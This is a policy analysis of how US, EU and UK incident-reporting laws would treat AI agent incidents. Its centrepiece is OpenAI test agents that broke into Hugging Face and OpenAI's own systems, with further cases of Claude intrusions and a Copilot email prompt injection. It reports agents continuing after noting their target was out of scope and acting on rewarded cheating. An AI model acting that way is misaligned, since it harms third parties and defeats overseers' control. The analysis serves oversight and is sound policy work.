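A related weakness, according to GovAI, is that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident. The provider must analyse the root cause, so it investigates its own model and its own mistakes. An outside investigator can correct a provider's account, as METR did with OpenAI's first account of why the agents attacked. The Commission could use its new powers to evaluate a model itself, but the Act does not oblige it to do so after every serious incident.

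It may also lack the staff. Days before the enforcement powers began, the evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By early October the Commission was being criticised for the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Reading the transcripts OpenAI gave METR would take one person about a century of working time, or all 36 people nearly three years if they did nothing else. The unit would therefore have to rely on AI analysis, as METR did, or examine only a small part of the records.

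## New York, Illinois and the bills before Congress

New York and Illinois have followed California in requiring developers of the most capable models to report incidents. Their deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but both states adopted California's narrow definition of an incident. Neither state's requirement has taken effect. Members of Congress have proposed broader measures, none of which is law, and they disagree about whether a federal law should replace the state ones.

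### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators pass an agreed set of changes, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.

The changes narrowed the reporting duty. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original version required developers to report any event suggesting that their model could cause critical harm. Examples included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of technical or organisational controls. Both examples fit the attack on Hugging Face fairly well. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack suggested that its model could cause critical harm, but the duty applied even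 if no one was hurt.

New York's final act uses California's term, "critical safety incident". *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists the same four kinds of incident as California's law, so access to model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states also define catastrophic risk identically, so California's high threshold applies in New York too.

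Developers must report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. As in California, they must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The department may pass reports to other public bodies, including the state attorney general, and from 2028 it will publish a yearly report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new office can also make rules, which might settle some questions that California left open, such as whether an automated scorer counts as part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". It could not remove the injury requirement, because that is in the act itself.

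### Illinois's SB 315

When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July, he said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the provisions on safety frameworks and audits following later. The duty to report incidents should therefore start on the same day as New York's.

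Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The 72 hours run from when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer therefore cannot wait to finish its investigation before reporting. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and told the public the next day. If the law had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July.

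Large developers must also send the emergency agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, as Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) notes. But the act's definitions closely follow those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm adds that the act reserves AI regulation to the state, so Chicago cannot make its own rules to cover what the act leaves out.

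### A break-in during a test

Suppose that in February 2027 a developer runs a hacking test on an unreleased model, and the model breaks into another company's systems and copies its source code. Both states' laws will be in force by then. It should not matter much that the model is unreleased, since the states' shared template covers models a developer has trained, whether or not it sells them.

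Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state definitions require actual harm, except where a model deceives its developer. No one was injured in this example, and the victim's lost code and repair bills fall far short of a billion dollars in damage. Unless the model also deceived its developer in the way these laws describe, the developer would probably not have to report the break-in to either state. If the model instead disrupted a hospital and a patient died, the developer would have to report it within 72 hours.

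The shorter deadline therefore achieves little without a wider definition. If the law had treated what OpenAI's responders found on 27 June as a reportable loss of control, a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers. California's 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, the day after those commands first ran.

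### The FRONTIER Act

The bill that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July included a wider definition. Rep. Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, cited the agents' escape as a reason to require reports, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident as the states but drops the injury requirement from two of them. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count, and so would any "loss of control of such model". *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the sponsors shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days in their June draft to 72 hours. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), reports would go to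 a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them.

| Law or bill | Report due | Who receives it | Start | Would it cover the July attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | No, according to that office |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | January 2027 | Probably not |
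| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | January 2027 | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce; attorneys general may opt in | Not law | Yes, as a loss of control |

The July text defines many terms but not loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face would qualify on any sensible reading. Anthropic's intrusions are harder to classify. Because Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that its targets were fictional, the company could argue that Claude did roughly what it was asked and that nobody lost control of it. Opus 4.7 carried on after concluding that its victim was real, which weakens that argument but doesn't rule it out.

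A very broad reading could instead produce too many reports, because even an agent that opens one forbidden web page has, in a small way, escaped control. The number might still be manageable. A federal office could read a short report on each of the 80 or more cases that California's Attorney General alleges at OpenAI, although it could not investigate them all as thoroughly as METR investigated one.

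The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company could then demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying the order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The federal government could restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through this power, so the bill would also remove some of the government's other options.

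The bill could also come to cover fewer companies over time, because the Under Secretary could raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. The revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). It also reverses the July bill's approach to state law. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised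 bill. The July definition of an incident is a good model for other legislators whatever happens to the bill, provided they define loss of control.

### MONITOR, SAFE AI and the kill switch

Two stronger proposals followed in early December. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that both, like the revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Its comparison of the bills covers approval, testing and liability but does not mention incident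 reports.

Requiring approval before release would have done little to prevent the July attack, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of it. The SAFE AI Act is more relevant to that case because government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, as well as before they sold them. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so Hugging Face could presumably have claimed its repair costs from OpenAI without showing that anyone there intended the attack.

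Liability gives a developer a direct financial reason to contain its agents, even in a test that no regulator knows about, but also a reason to keep quiet about incidents. Outside researchers were the first to publicly link the May attack on RubyGems to OpenAI's agents, in September. A victim that does not know whose agents attacked it cannot sue, so this kind of liability would work much better alongside a duty to report.

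The SAFE AI Act would also let NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require specified levels of human oversight. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the act passed, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem, and the July incident supports their view because it developed within about two months.

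The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill from Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would expressly require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Lieu's office. Developers would also have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or fully shut down a system, and the government could choose among these responses depending on how serious the incident was. Lieu cited OpenAI's disclosure when he presented the bill in July. The duty to preserve records would be useful on its own, as the loss of the agents' first message board showed.

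In October, Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). His support matters because the FRONTIER Act is also before his committee. But a kill switch helps only if somebody decides to use it, and on 27 June nobody at OpenAI decided to stop the tests.

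### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill among legislators, and Politico published it on 16 October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and could even make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the leaked bill, the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and defend the order afterwards. The difference could be important for agents because they work fast. In July, agents needed under 13 hours to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face, and few courts could hear evidence and rule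 in that time. Going to court first protects companies from careless or politically motivated orders, which is a reasonable concern, but a prompt hearing after the order would give them much of the same protection.

Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. The company said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

### States or Congress

The most disputed part of the federal bills has been preemption, where a federal law displaces state laws. OpenAI has proposed building a national standard from state laws, an approach it calls reverse federalism. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes how states would pass matching laws until these amounted to a national standard in practice, and Congress would then build on them. The shared elements would be published safety frameworks, incident reports and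 independent audits. Lehane warns that differing state laws would be hard to enforce and would divert money from safety, especially at small companies.

Uniform laws would be easier to follow. After a serious incident in 2027, a developer may have to file separate reports in three states, under two different deadlines. But a state that copies another's law also copies its mistakes. New York's legislators gave up a definition that might well have covered the July attack and adopted one that probably does not. Three states now share this gap, and each has to amend its law to close it. The first to do so would break the uniformity that OpenAI wants. OpenAI does not seem to hold strictly to uniformity itself, since in August it asked California for a monitoring duty that goes beyond the common template.

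Supporters of a single federal law also argue that the federal government has more expertise. Lehane points out that federal agencies have classified information and specialists that no state can match, and thinks states should not have to manage serious national security risks. A federal office that received every report could also notice that agents from two companies had exploited the same weakness, a pattern that officials in New York and Illinois might each miss.

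Trahan and Obernolte tried to keep the states involved. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes their June draft, the Great American AI Act, as a single standard with several enforcers. State attorneys general could receive confidential information from companies and would share enforcement with the federal Attorney General. The office compares this with the federal law on children's online privacy, which states also help to enforce. States could then enforce the law even if a lenient administration in Washington did not, though they would have no say in its content.

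The June draft would have suspended state laws for three years. A critic quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that this would turn a floor set by the states into a federal ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it displaced so much state law.

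The July FRONTIER Act was more limited. It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, while generally leaving states free to regulate AI deployment and use, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the sponsors' summary also listed existing laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, among those the bill would displace.

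The most practical objection was about timing. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill's market of private assessors would take years to set up, while state laws would lose their force immediately. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology had similarly warned that OpenAI's federal blueprint could leave a period when the state laws were gone and the federal system did not work yet. Congress could avoid this gap fairly easily by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is operating.

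For incident reports, the July bill would have replaced three state laws that probably don't cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face with a federal law that does. The objection that a weak federal law would displace strong state ones therefore does not fit the bill well. The better argument against preemption is that states could no longer fill gaps in the federal law. If the Commerce Department decided that a break-in during a test was not a loss of control, California could not require the report itself.

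The current bills avoid this problem because none of the three that Hashim and colleagues compared in December would override stronger state laws. They call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Companies would then face some duplicate reporting, but states can reduce the duplication without giving up their own laws. Davis Polk notes that New York's act already lets the new office in DFS accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports.

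Federal preemption of state AI laws could return. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override those laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through a bill of their choosing between the November elections and the start of the new Congress, Hashim and Irwin reported. The new Congress starts on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

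California may move sooner. A report commissioned by Governor Newsom and published on 18 November recommended giving the state powers to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said that from January he will work with the legislature on the recommendations. Hashim and colleagues consider the states the best hope for fast action. A law of this kind would go far beyond the common template and give AI companies a much stronger reason to ask Congress to preempt state law.

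### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has started asking AI companies about safety incidents without waiting for a new law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, as part of an inquiry it began in the summer into possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

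The FTC is relying on its long-standing power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which has no threshold of 50 deaths. It can also subpoena internal messages and logs that no state requires in an incident report. If a company told customers it had tested its models safely but knew it had not, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, much as California's Attorney General does in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

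It would be harder to apply the same power to the break-in itself. An unfair practice generally has to cause substantial injury to consumers, and the main victim in July was another company, although some of the private data agents copied belonged to its users. The FTC also has to at least suspect an incident before it can ask about it. It began this inquiry in a summer when the companies' incidents were in the news, and a subpoena would not have uncovered the agents on the German wiki while only OpenAI knew about them.

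## How agent incidents fit cyber-incident reporting law

Many organisations had to report break-ins long before AI agents became a concern, and the deadlines are mostly shorter than those in AI laws. Because the July incident at Hugging Face was a break-in, these older laws partly fill the gap that California left. A cyber law usually binds the organisation that was attacked or the maker of the flawed software, and neither may know whose agent was responsible. AI laws bind the model's developer, which may know little about the damage.

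### The main regimes

The broadest US law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), but its reporting duties have not started because CISA has not finished the rule they depend on. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that CISA missed an October 2025 deadline and sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was still under review on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

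The rule will apply to many owners and operators in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026). Information technology is one of the sectors, so the rule will probably cover some AI companies. It is hard to predict which ones, because the final text was not public when the law firm Wiley published *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* in October.

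Companies listed on US stock markets must also describe material cybersecurity incidents to investors in a public filing, under Item 1.05 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Form 8-K. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company itself decides whether an incident is material, and must do so without unreasonable delay.

In the EU, the NIS2 directive covers mainly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, from hospitals to cloud computing. They must send an early warning, then a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of the incident, and a final report a month after that. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations in any sector to report breaches of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices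 to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026.

The UK has its own version of the GDPR and a set of network security regulations from 2018. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would tighten those regulations by requiring a first notice of an incident within 24 hours and a full one within 72. It would also extend them to data centres and to incidents that could have a significant impact but have not yet had one.

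| Law | Who reports | To whom | First report due | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US, duties not yet in force) | Critical infrastructure companies | CISA | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred; making the payment |
| Form 8-K (US) | Listed companies | Investors, in a public filing | 4 business days | Deciding that the incident is material |
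| NIS2 (EU) | Organisations in listed sectors | National response team or regulator | 24 hours | Becoming aware of a significant incident |
| GDPR (EU and UK versions) | Organisations that control personal data | Data protection authority | 72 hours | Becoming aware of the breach |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and devices | National response team and the EU cyber agency, ENISA | 24 hours | Becoming aware of an exploited flaw or severe incident |
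| 2018 network regulations (UK) | Essential services and some digital services | Sector regulator, such as the ICO | 72 hours | Becoming aware of the incident |

### Hugging Face as the victim

Hugging Face said in its 16 July disclosure that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, but did not mention a data protection authority. It had reported an earlier break-in to both, according to *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024). Hugging Face may have notified an authority later in July without announcing it, or it may have had no duty to.

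Whether the GDPR required Hugging Face to report the breach depends largely on what the agents read. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face reported that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the hacking tests. The only customer records the agents read were operational metadata about searches. If someone could trace those searches to particular people, the GDPR applies to the metadata, but Hugging Face could still reasonably conclude that the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

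If the company became aware of a personal data breach on 13 July, the day the intrusion ended, its 72-hour deadline for reporting it under the GDPR would have run out on 16 July, when it was still working out whether the attack had affected customers' data. The GDPR lets an organisation send a first notice and add the missing facts later.

NIS2 might also apply, since Hugging Face rents out computing power for running models and could count as a cloud provider. Under a 2024 EU regulation, an incident at a cloud provider is significant if, for example, it exposes trade secrets or directly costs the provider more than €500,000 or 5% of its turnover, whichever is lower. The agents copied four private code repositories, so the attack arguably qualified. An incident is also significant if someone gains "suspectedly malicious" access that could cause severe disruption. Nobody at OpenAI intended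 the attack, but Hugging Face had good reason to suspect malice at the time, and a victim with 24 hours to send a warning can't be expected to work out the attacker's motives.

Even a prompt and complete report from Hugging Face would not have identified the source of the attack. The company did not know which model was behind it, let alone what OpenAI had asked the agents to do or how OpenAI had trained them. A regulator could have used the report to warn other websites about the methods, but not to tell OpenAI to stop the test.

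Some victims cannot report an attack because they never notice it. Anthropic had reached two organisations by 30 July, and neither had detected Claude's intrusion. In such cases, only requiring the developer to report would bring the incident to a regulator's attention.

### OpenAI as victim and source

OpenAI was itself a victim. Its agents took administrator control of its package service in June and of a research cluster in July. They also created network equipment in its cloud account, which OpenAI says may have exposed a small part of its internal infrastructure to internet traffic. Any company would treat this as a serious security incident if an outside hacker had done it.

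CIRCIA could cover such an incident even though the attacker was the company's own software, because US law defines a cyber incident by what happens to the system or its data and whether anyone had lawful authority for it. CIRCIA excludes incidents caused in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner, so companies can hire people to test their defences without having to report the result. OpenAI had asked its agents to break into practice targets, not the package service, so the exclusion probably would not apply.

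OpenAI would have a better argument that the incident wasn't severe enough to be covered. CIRCIA covers only substantial incidents, such as those that cause a substantial loss of confidentiality or disrupt a company's business, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. But agents read 956 stored secrets, which looks like a substantial loss of confidentiality even if no customer noticed.

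None of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to report what its agents did to Hugging Face. The SEC's definition comes closest, because it includes incidents "conducted through" a company's systems, but the incident must endanger that company's own systems or information. OpenAI was also not a listed company in July. If the CIRCIA rule had been in force, OpenAI might have had to file a report about its package service, but that report could have left out Hugging Face.

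Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, trace the problem to an assumption in conventional security reporting that a malicious attacker exploits a system and the system's operator suffers the harm. They distinguish security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. The July incident was a failure of both, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both needed protection from OpenAI's agents.

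JFrog, which makes the package software, would come under the Cyber Resilience Act. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in that software, and OpenAI told JFrog about the first on 6 July, before the Act's reporting duty began. If the same thing happened now, JFrog would have 24 hours to report a flaw once it had reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" had exploited it without the system owner's permission. OpenAI had not given permission, but a lawyer could argue that an agent trying to pass a test is not malicious. It would be odd for the duty to depend on that, since the flaw is just as dangerous to JFrog's other customers whatever the agent's intent. The Act would be clearer if it covered any unauthorised exploitation, malicious or not.

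### The starting event and the time limit

Suppose that in the summer of 2026 a law had required OpenAI to report agents that exceeded their authorised scope, whether or not anyone was hurt. The deadline would have depended on which discovery started the clock:

| Starting event | Due within 24 hours | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: responders trace network scanning to agents in a hacking test | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
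| 5 July: OpenAI opens a security incident | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face attack | 21 July | 23 July | 4 August |

The main intrusion took place from 11 to 13 July, and whether a report would have been due before then depends on when the clock started as well as on the length of the limit. If the clock started on 5 July, a report would have been due three days before the intrusion began under a 72-hour limit, and a week after it ended under a 15-day limit. If the clock started on 27 June, a 15-day limit would have expired during the attack. If it started on 20 July, even a 24-hour limit would have been far too late to prevent anything. Changing the limit from 72 hours to 15 days delays the report by 12 days, whereas moving the start from 27 June to 20 July delays it by 23.

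The wording that defines when a reporting period starts deserves as much attention from legislators as the period's length. SB 53 counts from when a developer discovers an incident, and Illinois counts from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. European data protection authorities consider an organisation aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that the breach happened. The SEC's test gives a company the most control, because the four days begin only once the company decides that the incident is material.

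On 27 June, the on-call staff already understood much of what the agents were doing, but the leaders who handled the next alert did not. If the reporting deadline depended only on what senior staff knew, a company could delay it by communicating badly. Basing the deadline on what on-call responders knew would avoid this, but it would also require companies to report some events that turned out to be harmless.

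The evidence was stronger by 5 July, when responders had found an unauthorised user account and plugins that could run commands on the server. That date is the most defensible starting date under the wording of cyber laws, because the findings established an administrator-level break-in regardless of why the agents acted.

A report on 8 July might still not have protected Hugging Face. It would probably have described a compromised server that OpenAI had already taken offline, with the credentials revoked and the software's maker informed, so an official would have had little reason to treat it as urgent. To be a useful warning, it would have had to mention that on 26 May agents had found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository on the site, where one agent then set up a web proxy. That would have given Hugging Face a reason to search for exposed tokens before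 agents found another 14 in a public dataset on 10 July. Even if the May activity played no part in the July attack, it was a good indication of what OpenAI's agents might try next.

### What an agent report should contain

CISA introduced a new reporting form on 9 November. Mascellino reports that it has questions on whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and that it describes the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue would suit much of the July attack, since agents stole credentials and moved between machines as human attackers do. The agents also started with a login that OpenAI gave them, as an insider might, but an ordinary insider threat does not involve hundreds of copies of a program trying to pass an exam. The form is useful for recognising a similar attack elsewhere, but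 a developer would not learn much from it about how to stop another agent from attempting one.

Investigators need to know why the agent acted as it did. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes into system factors, such as training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task and the available tools; and cognitive errors, meaning observable faults in how an agent takes in information, interprets it, decides and acts. They do not assume that it thinks like a person. In July, OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating, some of the tasks may have been impossible, and the package service gave agents a way out. Agents then noted that their target was out of scope but decided to continue. A cyber-incident report could record that the package service gave agents a way out and omit the other facts.

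Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should put in its report from what it should keep in case investigators ask. The report should include:

- the exact version of the model and of the system around it
- settings needed to rerun the events, such as the one that controls how random the model's output is
- each tool the agent had, what it could do and which information it could reach
- the relevant parts of the activity logs, with sensitive details removed.

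The company should keep the complete logs, including the model's recorded reasoning, and a history of changes to its training and software. It should also keep a record of the tools' state before and after the incident, because an agent's log may show that it clicked "buy" but not what was already in the shopping basket. In severe cases, investigators may need to rerun the same model in the same environment, which METR could not do at OpenAI.

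Like conventional incident notices, the public advisories on the Microsoft 365 Copilot exploit describe the attack but do not explain why the model obeyed the instruction hidden in an email. Ezell and colleagues note that the model may have mistaken the instruction for a request from the user, or recognised it as hostile and complied anyway. Microsoft fixed the exploit, but outsiders cannot judge whether the fix addresses the right fault without seeing the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and Microsoft's changes.

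Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, focus on attacks on agents, but they suggest that their description of an agent could also be used for cases like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their most useful idea for scope violations is to record how an agent was meant to operate separately from how it did. A report would list the tools the agent had and those it used, the independence its designers allowed and how much it exercised, and which agents were supposed to take part and which did. A reader could then see where the agent exceeded its permissions, provided the company had written them down.

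They also want a delegation record showing who gave the agent its task, who passed it on and whose identity the agent used for each action. Such a record would have helped in the case where an agent took another agent's "GO" as permission to continue. The message logs included the command, but only a record of who could authorise what would show that it carried no authority.

Companies also need to keep these records long enough. EU rules on high-risk AI systems require logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this could be too short if an attacker slowly plants harmful material in an agent's memory. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage at all. Ten weeks passed between the first attempt to get out through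 OpenAI's package service and the day OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, so under a 30-day rule all the records from May would have been gone by then.

### The dangers of a detailed report

An agent's full log is valuable to an attacker. OpenAI's message board held working credentials for another company's systems, so a complete copy in a government office would have been a serious risk if that office had poor security. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that somebody could attack a company mainly to force it to reveal confidential information in the report that follows. They also warn that an attacker who knows the reporting rules might design an attack that the required fields would not capture, and that attackers could manipulate agents used to write reports into leaking secrets.

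They propose keeping the evidence separate from the report and varying the detail according to who will read it. For standard reports, they prefer fixed categories to free text, with categories broad enough that nobody can identify a company from them. This suits published statistics but works less well for a regulator who needs early warning, because new behaviour rarely fits an existing category. In May 2026, a form would have been unlikely to include a box for agents leaving one another notes in a software store, and one plain sentence about it would have been more useful than several ticked boxes. A confidential report with a short description, supported by logs that the company keeps, would probably be a better compromise.

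### Joining the regimes

To prevent duplicate reports, SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard declares this to the Office, and any breach of that standard then also counts as a breach of SB 53.

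CIRCIA is unlikely to qualify. Its deadline is shorter than California's, but its purpose is to protect infrastructure from cyber incidents, and it would not cover a model that deceived its developer without compromising a system. A law like the July FRONTIER Act would fit much better. One weakness of the clause is that the federal standard does not have to require any report to California, so the state might not learn of incidents unless the federal government passed them on.

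Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that helps run a power grid. For certain high-risk systems, a provider that already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law has to report only infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act. An electricity company that built its own grid software might therefore report a blackout under NIS2 alone. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but according to Pustozerova and colleagues, the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. They add that the reporting duty depends on harm, so it does not cover a hijacked agent that has not yet hurt anyone.

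This relief does not cover Article 55, which applies to developers of the most capable models. A developer in OpenAI's position could have to file one report with the AI Office about what its model did and another with a national cyber authority about the damage to its own systems. The reports would contain different information but much of the same timeline.

The European Commission proposed a more practical solution in its Digital Omnibus package in November 2025. Companies would submit reports through a single online entry point run by ENISA, which would pass them to the right authorities. The entry point would cover NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws, but not the AI Act. The package would also extend the GDPR's reporting deadline to 96 hours and require a report only if a breach was likely to put people at high risk, so a victim like Hugging Face would be less likely to report.

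Adding the AI Act to a shared reporting portal would save companies some paperwork, but the larger benefit would be letting one office compare the source's report with the victim's. During its investigation, Hugging Face found the address of OpenAI's package service, which OpenAI already knew agents had compromised on 5 July. If OpenAI had reported that address by 8 July and Hugging Face had reported it on 16 July, a simple search could have connected the two incidents four days before the companies did. Agents attacked more of OpenAI's systems during those four days. The portal would make such connections possible only if both reports included searchable technical details and somebody had the authority to compare them.

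The US has the beginnings of a similar arrangement. CIRCIA lets a company skip its report to CISA if it has already given another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, and that agency has agreed to share the information with CISA. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA's final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). If Congress creates a federal office for AI incidents, a sharing agreement between that office and CISA would be an easy first step.

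### Duplication and noise

Companies already complain about the number of reports they owe. A single incident at a US utility can require several federal reports, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. Mondaq's *CISA reopens comment opportunity on cyber incident reporting requirements* (2026) describes fears that a broad definition would flood CISA with unimportant reports and make companies that had just been attacked hand over sensitive information. New duties to report agent incidents could make both problems worse, since the people who write the reports are often also trying to stop the attack.

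Several reports on the same incident can be useful. In a case like July's, OpenAI, Hugging Face, JFrog and the customer whose Modal-hosted application the agents took over might each describe the attack from their own position, and no single company could have supplied the full account. Sending the same account to California, New York, Illinois and the EU in four formats is much less useful. Governments could remove most of that extra work by adopting a common form, with an added page for developers to complete when an agent was involved.

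The fear of too many reports is more convincing for companies that deploy AI agents than for those that develop frontier models. In its 2024 proposal, CISA estimated that CIRCIA would cover about 316,000 organisations, which would file roughly 210,000 reports by 2033. Far fewer companies develop frontier models. If 30 of them each reported an incident every week, they would file 1,560 reports a year, which a small office could read. Deployers are far more numerous, so a duty on them would have to be much narrower.

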